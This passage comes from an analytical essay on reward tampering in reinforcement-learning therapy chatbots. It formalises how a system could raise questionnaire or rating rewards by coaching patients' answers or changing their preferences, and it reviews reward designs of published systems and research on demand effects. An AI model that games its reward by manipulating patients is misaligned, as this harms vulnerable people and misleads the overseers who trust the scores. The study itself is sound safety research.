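If the reward comes from a fixed questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and the chatbot changes what the patient believes about their symptoms, this is transition tampering. If the chatbot changes only which boxes the patient ticks, this better fits a category that Everitt and colleagues describe in their work on reward tampering, where an agent leaves the reward function alone but corrupts the information that function receives about the world. The PHQ-9 score is still the correct sum of the nine answers, but the answers no longer describe the patient's last two weeks.

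An appendix by Kasirzadeh and Evans comes closest to this case. In it, the reward depends on observations of the user, such as time spent on an article. A second hidden variable, $\theta^R$, represents how the user tends to respond, and recommendations can change it as well as $\theta^T$. In therapy, $\theta^R$ would be the patient's way of answering and $\theta^T$ their beliefs and preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans expect the two to be correlated, which is plausible for patients too, since someone who comes to think highly of a chatbot may also become more eager to please it.

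Some rewards do let patients change the scoring rule. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings and then use its predictions as the reward. If the chatbot influences the patients whose ratings train that model, it changes the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues call this "feedback tampering". A chatbot rewarded for the share of a patient's goals that are reached also changes the rule if it talks the patient out of unmet goals, because the list of goals is part of the rule.

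These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of tampering may do nothing to prevent another. Locking the scoring code, for example, leaves the patient's answers as easy to change as before. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that several proposed remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden variables do not affect the next state. A recommender cannot meet this condition because its state includes clicks, which reflect users' interests. Neither can a therapy chatbot whose state includes transcripts of patients describing their thoughts.

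### When the person giving the reward changes

All of this leaves open whose evaluation should count if treatment changes how the patient evaluates things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this problem. An ordinary Markov decision process, the formal setting of reinforcement learning, has one fixed reward function. Their "dynamic reward" version has a family of them:

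$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of external states and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next external state and the next cognitive state. $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state $\theta$. A patient can rate the same session 4 in one cognitive state and 8 in another.

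A designer then has to choose which evaluations to add up. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are these, for a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The real-time objective scores each step by the person's standards at that step. Adding up the ratings a patient gives after each session comes close to this. The final objective scores every step by the person's standards at the end, much as when a patient looks back and rates the whole course of treatment. The initial objective scores every step by the person's standards at the start. A developer would approximate this by learning a patient's preferences before treatment and never updating them. The PHQ-9 fits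 the scheme loosely because it covers symptoms rather than the chatbot's conduct, but the patient fills in the last form after any changes the chatbot has caused.

The main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the objectives give these totals:

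| Objective | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob lowers the reward by 100 at the first step and raises it from then on. The final objective has no such penalty, because the converted Bob also approves of his own conversion, so converting him is the best policy even with a single step. Only the initial objective protects him, and only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that objective would be to keep him one.

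Bob's ranking of the two actions reverses, but the real-time objective can reward influence even when a person's ranking stays the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who at first scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. In both states the person prefers to be left alone, by the same 5 points. Over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total reward of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Similarly, a patient might like the same things in a session as before but rate every session more generously. A chatbot trained on the sum of session ratings would gain by making patients more generous, even though none of them would have asked for this before or after the change.

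Carroll and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the initial objective with a thought experiment about a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what a patient called Charlie currently prefers and trains the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise reward by that standard. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, Carroll and colleagues expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The result depends on what the developer asks. A patient can endorse the thought "I am better off alone" and still give a high rating to a therapist who challenges it, in which case the initial objective would reward the challenge. But the problem is real for patients who dislike being challenged, and many therapists would say that this avoidance is part of what they treat.

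### Whether influence is always bad

Carroll and colleagues say an objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with the agent doing nothing. This inaction baseline matters in depression because many patients change without treatment. The definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. If a chatbot helps a patient return to work and the job then changes the patient's priorities, the chatbot's objective can have an influence incentive even though the new priorities added nothing to its reward.

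By this standard, almost any reward that leads to effective therapy has an influence incentive, because mood and beliefs are part of the cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired, but once energised she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

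One objection to this approach is that the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, Bob should have scored it at −10,000, and the real-time objective would then have favoured leaving him unchanged over any reasonable horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his scores in the same way, and each version could keep raising its scores to outweigh the other's. The real-time objective also treats a point from one version of a person as worth as much as a point from another. Adding up session ratings relies on the same assumption, because a 9 from week 1 can be meaningfully added to a 9 from week 12 only if the patient means the same thing by both.

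### The horizon theorem

In Bob's case, conversion becomes worthwhile under the real-time objective at a horizon of three steps. With two steps it earns 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern is general under certain conditions:

- The numbers of states, actions and cognitive states are finite, and the person has exactly two cognitive states, original and influenced.
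- Nothing is left to chance, so each action in a given situation always has the same result.
- The agent can reach a state in which a particular action moves the person into the influenced cognitive state, and the person can never return.
- Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after influence than any policy can earn without it.

The last condition is an inequality:

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{inf}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{orig}}) > \epsilon$$

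Here $\bar{r}$ is the average real-time reward per step over an infinitely long run, $s'$ is the state just after the influence, $s_0$ is the starting state, $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies that never influence the person, and $\epsilon$ is a positive number. If these conditions hold, all policies that are optimal under the real-time objective influence the person for every sufficiently long horizon.

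The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that keeps growing. Getting the person into the influenced state takes a fixed number of steps, during which the agent may lose a good deal of reward. After that, the influencing policy earns at least $\epsilon$ more per step on average than each alternative, so its advantage eventually exceeds any fixed loss. Bob's case does not strictly meet the conditions, since he can return to his original state, but the arithmetic is similar. Over $H$ steps, conversion earns $100(H-1) - 100$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so conversion earns more once $H$ exceeds about 2.2.

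Patients meet the conditions even less well. They have more than two states of mind, their responses vary, and many changes in how they answer wear off. The theorem is also about rewards that keep arriving, not a single score at week 12. Its conclusion applies to good influence as well as bad, so if a recovered patient gives higher ratings for years, a long horizon favours making them well. The theorem does undermine the hope that an initial downside for the patient, such as dislike of being manipulated, will be enough to deter the agent. If the influence lasts and increases the reward, the gains over a long enough horizon outweigh that downside.

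### Short and long horizons

A natural response is to shorten the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this removes some incentives. In training, an agent cannot carry out a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon allows, and an agent with little time left may not gain enough from influence to make it worthwhile. A chatbot trained on one session at a time would have no reason to spend months persuading a patient to expect less from life.

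However, some influence increases the reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. Clickbait is the best choice for a program that maximises only the next click, while a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A therapy chatbot that always reassures its patient because reassurance earns a higher rating today has the same problem.

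Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one incentive and introduce another, and a single kind of influence may earn more reward than leaving the person alone only at intermediate horizons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

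The same thing happens in the 12-week example if the patient fills in the questionnaire some time after treatment ends. Suppose the coached offset of 6 points fades by 1 a week once the sessions stop, while the real gains last. If the patient fills in the questionnaire $w$ weeks later, ten weeks of treatment and two of coaching earn $10 + (6 - w) = 16 - w$, for $w$ up to 6, while twelve weeks of treatment still earn 12. Coaching therefore earns more only when the delay is less than 4 weeks. It leads by 14 to 12 at two weeks, ties at four, and trails by 10 to 12 at six.

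A follow-up score can thus remove the incentive, but only for changes that fade faster than real improvement. If coaching had left the patient with a lasting belief that their exhaustion was normal, no follow-up date would make treatment the better policy. Waiting also gives the chatbot less feedback, because it receives one score per patient every four months and more patients will have stopped answering by then.

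Rewarding the chatbot more often can increase the advantage of coaching. Suppose that each week it earns the full fall in reported severity since baseline, and that these rewards add up as they do under the real-time objective. Suppose also that the coached offset lasts as long as the sessions do. Twelve weeks of treatment earn 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78. Two weeks of coaching followed by ten of treatment earn 3 + 6 + 7 + 8 + … + 16 = 124. The patient's final severity is 8, as before, but the advantage of coaching has grown from 4 points to 46 because the lower answers count every week.

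A developer may not know how long a system's effective horizon is. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as total viewing time in a session. Such a recommender selects only the next item, but if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximises the long-term measure. A chatbot that picked each reply for its predicted effect on the week-12 PHQ-9 score would likewise have an effective horizon of up to 12 weeks, even if its designers described it as looking one message ahead.

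### Whether training finds the route

An incentive affects patients only if the algorithm learns to act on it. To learn this, the algorithm must at some point try the action that changes the answers, and the resulting rise in reward must be distinguishable from the effects of everything else that influences a patient's score. The algorithm does not need any concept of a patient's beliefs or honesty. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, expect such incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but leave open whether this requires advanced causal reasoning, since "competence often precedes comprehension".

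The size of the effect matters more than how the algorithm represents it. In the 12-week example, a week of coaching moves the report by 3 points and a week of treatment by 1. Suppose scores for patients who receive the same care have a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher using a conventional test would need about 390 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, but only about 44 in each to detect a 3-point effect. A learning algorithm does not run significance tests, but it has to find the same effects in equally noisy data, so it may learn that coaching improves scores long before it learns which treatment does.

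An agent's range of actions limits what it can discover. One that only chooses among a few forms of cognitive behavioural therapy each week, as in the chronic pain trial, has little chance to coach anyone's answers, but a chatbot that writes its own messages has many opportunities to do so. It will sometimes tell a patient "you seem so much better than when we started", because people say such things. The remark may encourage the patient to get out more, make them reluctant to report a bad fortnight, or both. If patients who receive it then report lower scores, training makes the chatbot more likely to say it again, by the same amount whichever effect lowered the scores.

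## What therapeutic learning systems are rewarded for

The examples so far have assumed a chatbot whose reward is based on PHQ-9 totals. A real system's reward is the number its developers give the learning algorithm, which often differs from the outcome they report at the end of a study. Some developers use patients' own ratings of mood or effort. Others use software that measures how much patients disclose or how happy they seem, or a language model that grades the conversation. Most of these systems have learned only from simulated patients or from data researchers had already collected.

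### Ratings of mood

The StayWell trial is the clearest case of an algorithm choosing messages for real patients and learning from how they said they felt. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports a final sample of 1,121 adults, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one of three versions of a 60-day programme. One group received tips that the algorithm chose, one received randomly chosen tips, and one received only a daily question about mood.

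Each morning the algorithm chose one of six kinds of tip, drawn from CBT and a related treatment called dialectical behaviour therapy, or chose to send none. It also chose whether to send the tip in the morning, early afternoon or late afternoon. Three hours after the tip, the person received another text: "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" The algorithm fitted a separate statistical model to each person's replies and used it to choose whatever it predicted would bring a high rating. As described, each choice was optimised for a single rating, so the algorithm was not rewarded for influence that takes weeks.

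The algorithm also had little scope for coaching, because the researchers had written all 192 messages in advance. But it could raise ratings more subtly through timing. The mood question follows the tip by three hours, so choosing when to send the tip also determines when the patient rates their mood. If a patient feels low at noon and better by evening, sending the tip at 4 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. would raise the rating without improving any hour of the patient's day. The higher ratings would be a report shift, even though each was truthful.

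Missing replies could also bias the algorithm. Participants who received its tips answered 74% of the mood questions. If a patient doesn't reply on bad days and the algorithm learns only from replies, it can overrate a kind of tip that tends to precede bad days. The researchers suspected that missing ratings had hurt the algorithm's performance.

After 60 days, PHQ-8 scores had fallen by 3.14 points with the algorithm's tips, 2.50 with random tips and 2.66 with the mood question alone. These differences were not statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, the algorithm's tips did better than random ones by 1.18 points among participants who started with a score below 10, but showed no such advantage among those with more severe symptoms.

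The researchers compared the three groups on PHQ-8 scores, GAD-7 scores and response rates, but not on the mood ratings. The trial therefore can't show whether the algorithm raised its own reward, or whether the ratings rose by more than patients' condition improved. The PHQ-8 could have served as an independent measure for such a test, since the algorithm never learned from it.

### Ratings of effort

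Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built several virtual coaches for people preparing to quit smoking. The coach suggests an activity, such as writing down reasons to quit. At the next session, it asks how much effort the person put into the activity, from 0 to 10, and learns from the answer. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) describes an early version that chose how to persuade users to do their activities. Such a coach can mention the experience of peers, which might make the user try harder but also hints at how much effort is normal to report.

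A later system reuses the effort-based reward. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* (2025), Albers, Melo and colleagues studied a virtual coach called Kai and used reinforcement learning to decide when a human coach should send the user a message as well. If $e$ is the reported effort and $\bar e$ is the average across participants, the reward is:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e}{2\bar e} & \text{if } e < \bar e \\[2ex] 0.5 & \text{if } e = \bar e \\[1ex] 1 - \dfrac{10-e}{2(10-\bar e)} & \text{if } e > \bar e \end{cases}$$

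The average reported effort was 5.74, so a report of 3 gives a reward of about 0.26 and a report of 8 gives about 0.77. The basic reward uses no other information about the user, although the researchers could subtract a penalty for each human message to reflect the coaches' limited time.

To collect training data, the researchers gave 679 daily smokers and vapers a 20% chance of receiving a human message after each session. The message made almost no difference to the effort people reported at the next session, but people who had received one at any earlier point reported 0.39 points more effort than those who had not. In simulations based on these data, the best policy eventually raised average reported effort to 7.08, compared with 6.32 if no one received human messages. No smoker has yet used a version of Kai that follows this policy, and the researchers did not examine whether people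 quit.

The obvious worry is a report shift, since someone who has had a friendly personal message from a coach may feel that they owe the coach a good report. The researchers told participants that their pay did not depend on what they reported, which removes a financial motive for exaggeration but not a social one. Return rates, which the researchers could observe directly, barely differed. Of those who received a message after the first session, 87.3% came back for the second, compared with 86.1% of the others. This is only weak evidence of exaggeration, because people can try harder at an activity without becoming more likely to return, and the researchers paid for every completed session, which gave everyone a reason to come back.

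A coach called Mel has a more elaborate reward. In *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* (2025), Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman combined users' effort ratings with the judgment of four smoking cessation experts. The experts' ratings produced six competencies that help people quit, including motivation, practical skills and insight into personal strengths. They also determined how much each activity contributes to each competency. Mel's reward for an activity is:

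$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \min\{p_j,\ 1 - c_j\}$$

Here $c_j$ is the user's current level of competency $j$, from 0 to 1, and $p_j$ is the activity's contribution to that competency multiplied by the reported effort, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The result is rounded to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Suppose an activity contributes 0.7 to motivation and nothing else. A user who reports an effort of 0.5 gives Mel a reward of 0.33, and one who reports full effort gives it 0.67, whether or not they tried any harder. The cap limits the effect of exaggeration, because a competency brings no further reward once it reaches 1, so Mel can never earn more than 6 from one user.

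Mel also provides a rare test of whether training favours changing what people believe. Nine of its 53 activities are meant only to persuade users that a competency is useful, for example by explaining how motivation helps with cravings. These activities bring no reward themselves, and increase later reward only if the user's new belief leads them to report more effort on later activities.

The researchers gathered data from 542 smokers who received randomly chosen activities. The persuasive activities appeared to work, but only modestly, raising the average rating of the relevant competency's usefulness by between 0.17 and 1.39 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The researchers then used these data to calculate the best policy and several simpler ones for comparison. None of these policies included any of the nine persuasive activities.

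Poor exploration cannot explain this result, because the calculation considered every activity in every state. The argument's third premise failed here because changing beliefs brought less reward than building competencies directly. However, the model recorded each belief only as above or below average, which hides small shifts. The finding also depends on how the reward is defined. Albers and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to change users' beliefs as a goal in itself could add belief change to the reward, and persuasion would then be rewarded immediately.

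In simulations, Mel's best policy built 91% of the competencies in five activities, while randomly chosen activities built 54%. Those percentages are calculated from the same effort ratings and expert weights as the reward, and nobody tested whether users had become more skilled or motivated. The policy may be good at choosing activities that teach people something, or it may partly be good at choosing activities for which people report high effort.

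### Engagement and self-disclosure

A developer can avoid asking patients for ratings by measuring how they talk. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepSAGE*, a system that conducts a first session of CBT in eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. A learned policy chooses what the next reply should do, such as offer support, clarify a point or help the client identify feelings, and a language model writes it. After each exchange, the reward is:

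$$R_t = \alpha\,\mathrm{Rel}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SDC}_t - \lambda T_t$$

$\mathrm{Rel}_t$ measures how well the counsellor's reply follows from what the client said and fits the goal of the stage. $\mathrm{SDC}_t$, the self-disclosure count, measures how often the client uses words such as "I" and "my" and mentions personal matters such as family or work. $T_t$ is the number of turns spent in the current stage. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.001.

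This formula does not include how the client feels. A client who replies "I can't sleep, I hate my job and I think my sister avoids me" scores higher on self-disclosure than one who replies "Much better, thanks". Disclosure is often useful in a first session, when a counsellor needs to learn about the client's problems. But over months of treatment, the same reward could favour a counsellor who keeps clients dwelling on their problems.

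The penalty for long stages is also very small. No stage lasts more than ten turns, so the penalty never exceeds 0.01 per turn, while a reply full of self-disclosure can add 0.5. Almost every turn earns some reward, so a longer conversation earns more in total. A separate program moves the session on when the client's reply meets the goal of the stage, but the policy could delay this by eliciting replies that do not quite meet it.

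DeepSAGE does not seem to have learned to prolong sessions. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on clients simulated by a language model, and over 100 simulated sessions it best balanced meeting the stages' goals with keeping sessions short. It also drew more engagement and openness from the simulated clients than six alternatives did. However, the researchers measured openness with the self-disclosure count, which DeepSAGE was rewarded for raising, so the greater openness does not show that a client would benefit.

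Their measure of emotional relief has another weakness, because it subtracts the client's lowest level of distress during the session from the level at the start. A client who feels better for one reply but leaves in tears would count as relieved. This measure was not part of the reward, but a policy trained on it would need to lower the client's distress only briefly in each session. Zhang and colleagues say their results concern control of the dialogue and do not establish clinical effectiveness.

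### Observed emotion

Questionnaires suit some patients badly. People with dementia may struggle to recall two weeks of symptoms, which makes their immediate reactions an attractive alternative. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, designed a reward of this kind for a robot that uses pictures and questions to prompt memories. The robot can ask an easy, moderate or difficult question, repeat or explain it, or comfort the patient. Its reward is the sum of these amounts:

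| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| No response | −2 |
| Irrelevant response | 0.3 to 1.75, depending on the robot's action |
| Relevant response | 0.75 to 3, depending on the robot's action |
| Negative, neutral or positive emotion | −3, 1 or 2 |
| Patient confused or not confused | −2.5 or 2 |
| Session ends early | −200 |
| Session reaches its goal or 50 rounds | 15 |

The robot also receives a bonus for introducing a new memory prompt. It receives the highest rewards when the patient answers difficult questions, which discourages it from keeping the patient cheerful with easy conversation.

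The emotion term still rewards pleasantness over anything the patient might value more. If a woman cries at a photograph of her late husband, the robot loses points, even if she would have chosen to remember him. A robot that relies on a camera or microphone could also earn points by prompting smiles that do not reflect how the patient feels.

The penalty for ending early is a bigger concern. It equals the reward from about 29 of the best possible rounds, excluding the bonus for new prompts. If it applied whenever a patient wanted to stop, the robot would have a strong incentive to keep them talking. The designers included one protection that training cannot remove, a fixed rule that makes the robot offer the patient a choice when their distress or confusion persists.

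Zhao and colleagues trained the robot's policy on a simulated patient. The policy learned faster when given knowledge of which actions tend to cause which reactions, although ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned nearly the same reward. They also put a fixed policy into the instructions for GPT-5, a language model, and had it infer the patient's state from the conversation. GPT-5 sometimes treated a patient who could not elaborate as confused rather than disengaged. If its judgments had also been used to calculate the reward, the policy would have learned from incorrect rewards.

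RLVER, a 2025 method for training language models, uses a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Dynamic Strategy Generation in Personalized Psychological Counseling* (Chen and Zhen, 2025) describes a system that chooses counselling strategies. Its reward is a weighted sum of three scores: how positive the user's emotions appear, how engaged the user is, and how effective the strategy was. A user can score well on the first two, or give a session a high rating, without being any less depressed.

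Chen and Zhen trained the system on synthetic conversations, then tested it on anonymised sessions from a mental health chatbot platform. They report average falls of 1.1 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.6 on the GAD-7, and an 11.1% rise in engagement. The falls are small, and the comparison behind them is hard to trust because the table of rival methods includes "randomized controlled trial", which is a way of testing treatments. The study is still a useful example of the gap between reward and outcome, because the PHQ-9 was used to measure the results but was not part of the reward.

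### Composite scores and expert rubrics

Combining several measures is meant to make a reward harder to exploit. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to suggest replies for therapists to use. The reward scores each reply on text quality, emotional fit, relevance to the patient's situation, empathy and tone. Zhang and Ive argue that it is hard to score well on all five with stock phrases. That is plausible for crude tricks such as repeating one sympathetic sentence, but none of the five scores depends on whether a patient gets better.

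This system cannot influence anyone during training, because it learns from existing conversations. They come from *In Treatment*, a television drama in which actors play a therapist and his patients. For the emotional part of the reward, the model labels its own reply with an emotion, and it earns more if the label suits the one in the dataset. Training raised its accuracy on these labels from the original model's 66.96% to 99.34%. Most of the therapists' lines in the dataset are labeled "neutral", so this accuracy is little evidence that the model can tell which emotion a patient needs from a therapist.

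*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to a clinical examination score. The agent interviews a simulated patient, then proposes possible diagnoses and a plan. A second language model grades the transcript against a clinical rubric, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat conduct that earns high grades. The aims include accurate diagnosis, good communication and safety. Developers can check a diagnosis against the history they wrote for the simulated patient, but they have no such reference for a real patient.

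An intake interview is meant to assess the patient's condition, not change it, so the reward gives the agent little incentive to alter the patient's mood or wishes. The agent is more likely to learn to satisfy the grader. To test for this, the researchers had 32 psychiatrists play patients and 15 others rate the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained agent received the higher rating in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs. It averaged 3.04 on an 18-item scale of clinical skill from 1 to 5, compared with 2.32 before training.

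These human ratings are good evidence that the agent did more than learn what the grader scores highly. The agent could have taken a shortcut by recording answers the patient never gave. Raters found invented clinical details in 1 of the trained agent's 60 interviews and in 5 of the original model's, so training does not seem to have encouraged this, though the difference could be due to chance.

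The trained agent's interviews had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8. A rubric that gives credit for each topic covered would favour long interviews, and a psychiatrist playing a patient may tolerate 60 questions better than someone who is exhausted and depressed. Fostering the relationship was the only one of the 18 skills that did not show a statistically significant improvement. The trained agent left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews. In adversarial tests, it underestimated the urgency of 12.9% of acute safety risks, down from 30.5% before training.

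### Training and selection on questionnaire scores

None of these published reward formulas has a PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score as a term. Only one of the learned policies has chosen treatment for patients in a randomised trial:

| System | Source of the reward | Who has encountered the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| StayWell | Patients' mood ratings | 378 adults in a randomised trial |
| Kai | Users' effort ratings | Simulated smokers and vapers |
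| Mel | Users' effort ratings and experts' weights | Simulated smokers |
| DeepSAGE | Software's scores for the conversation | Simulated clients |
| Reminiscence robot | Labels for response, emotion and confusion | A simulated patient |
| Counselling-strategy system | Scores for emotion, engagement and effectiveness | Users of a chatbot platform, by its developers' account |
| GPT-2 dialogue model | Software's scores for the text | No patients |
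| Psychiatric intake agent | A language model's grade | Psychiatrists playing patients |

Users of Ash, a commercial chatbot, fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, but its makers do not describe training it on the scores. Hull and colleagues report that Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, first trained the model on mental health data that included more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, then refined it using annotations by clinicians. They present the questionnaires as outcome measures and as a way for users to follow their own progress. They call the training "multi-stage" without listing every stage, so their account does not rule out the use of scores at some point.

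On this evidence, no deployed system is known to train directly on questionnaire scores. The sample is small and consists mostly of academic prototypes, whose developers have more reason than companies to publish a reward formula. Developers of general-purpose chatbots also train on users' approval, which is another way patients' answers enter training.

A developer can reward changed answers without training on them. If a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose patients report the largest fall in PHQ-9 scores, it selects for lower scores, regardless of what caused them. In the 12-week example, the company would keep the version that spends two weeks coaching.

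Selection is weaker than training because it can only choose among versions that someone has already built, but it can still matter. Suppose a company tests ten versions on 100 patients each and keeps the one with the largest average drop in depression scores. The versions treat depression equally well but differ in how far they coax patients' answers downwards, with a standard deviation of 1 point between versions. Changes in individual patients' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, about the same as for the PHQ-8 in StayWell. If the differences between versions and between patients are normally distributed, the chosen version will on average lower answers by about 1.4 points more than a typical version, with no added benefit to patients.

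If the ten versions also differ by the same amount in how well they treat depression, and this is unrelated to how much they coax, the winner will on average lower PHQ-9 scores by about 2 points more than the average version. About 1 point of that would come from real improvement and 1 point from coaxed answers, but the company could not tell this from the scores.

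## How far patients' answers move without a change in their condition

The calculation with ten versions of a chatbot assumed the argument's second premise, that a chatbot can lead patients to give lower answers. Psychologists have tested versions of this premise for decades, because a study is of little use if its participants say whatever they think the researcher hopes to hear. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on volunteers rather than from therapy. It also rarely separates a report shift from a belief shift, since a person who has come to believe that a treatment works gives the same answer as a person who merely says so.

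### The good subject

The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of demand characteristics around 1960. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) recounts that he was struck by how helpful research participants were. They believed in the importance of science and tried to advance it by playing the "good subject", which meant working out, without being told, what the researcher hoped to find and acting accordingly.

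Orne's later definition of demand characteristics covers cues that influence either behaviour or self-reported experience, and the difference matters a great deal to a patient. Suppose a depressed patient senses that the chatbot's questions are all meant to encourage them to see more of their friends. The patient benefits if this cue leads them to phone a friend, but if they only say that they phoned, the result is a report shift.

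Patients in therapy can also guess the hoped-for answer more easily than volunteers in many experiments can. A volunteer may not know which response would support the hypothesis, but anyone who fills in the PHQ-9 during treatment for depression knows that reporting fewer symptoms counts as improvement.

### Demand effects outside the laboratory

McCambridge and colleagues searched for studies designed to measure how demand characteristics affect behaviour outside the laboratory. They found seven among 3,505 references. Only one was an experiment, and none involved patients in psychotherapy.

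The trial with the neatest design told American college students how their drinking compared with that of their peers. Such feedback makes it fairly obvious that the researchers hope to hear about less drinking. Two weeks after the follow-up questionnaire, researchers telephoned 77 of the students for what seemed to be an unrelated survey about parties at football stadiums, and asked the same questions about alcohol. Students who had understated their drinking to please the first researchers had less reason to do so on the phone, but the two sets of answers did not differ, either overall or between the groups. This is evidence against a large report shift, though a small sample could miss a modest one, and students who had understated their drinking may have repeated the figure to stay consistent.

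In two British trials, researchers encouraged students to eat more fruit and vegetables, then asked them what they thought the study was for. Students who had worked out the purpose reported no more improvement than those who had not. But in the longer trial, only 58 of 425 had worked it out. Some of the older studies did find effects, but on behavior rather than answers. In one, 14 teenagers in an American corrections unit behaved differently while they knew someone was observing them.

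McCambridge and colleagues concluded that the studies they reviewed were too few and too weak to establish much. Their review also left out studies that measured only moods or thoughts, which are most of what a depression questionnaire covers.

### Telling people what the study expects

Experiments in which researchers tell participants what result they expect give a firmer estimate. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 such studies. On average, participants shifted their responses towards the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). If patients' PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, this shift is about 1 point.

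The effects varied widely around this average. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89. At the low end, participants would move away from the hypothesis, and at the high end they would shift toward it by about 4.5 points on the PHQ-9. If the effects are normally distributed, roughly a quarter of them run against the hypothesis and a fifth are larger than 0.5.

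Online participants may be harder to sway. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, gave 2,252 experienced survey-takers either a cue about the expected result or no cue. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Telling them that the researchers expected generosity raised the share who thought this was the hypothesis from 14% to 57%, but the average gift rose only from 32 to 35 cents, a difference that chance could explain.

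Another experiment by Woodley and colleagues resembled a treatment with no active ingredient. Participants saw subliminal images of a politician. Before and afterwards, they rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group received cues that the study expected warmer feelings, and 60% of that group thought it did, compared with 31% of the control group. But the cued group's ratings rose by only 0.04 points, while the control group's rose by 0.14. Across all three experiments, the researchers could rule out a demand effect larger than 0.20 standard deviations.

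A patient's situation differs from that of these participants in ways that could matter a good deal. Woodley and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were anonymous and had no rapport with the experimenter, may have felt little incentive to help. Most participants in the image experiment also thought the images would not affect anyone. A patient who has talked to a chatbot every day for a month may have grown attached to it and probably hopes the treatment works.

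More personal appeals sometimes have larger effects. Woodley and colleagues cite earlier experiments with economic games, in which researchers told participants that choosing a certain way would do the researchers a favour. This shifted participants' choices by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. But another team made equally direct requests in four other tasks and found small, inconsistent effects.

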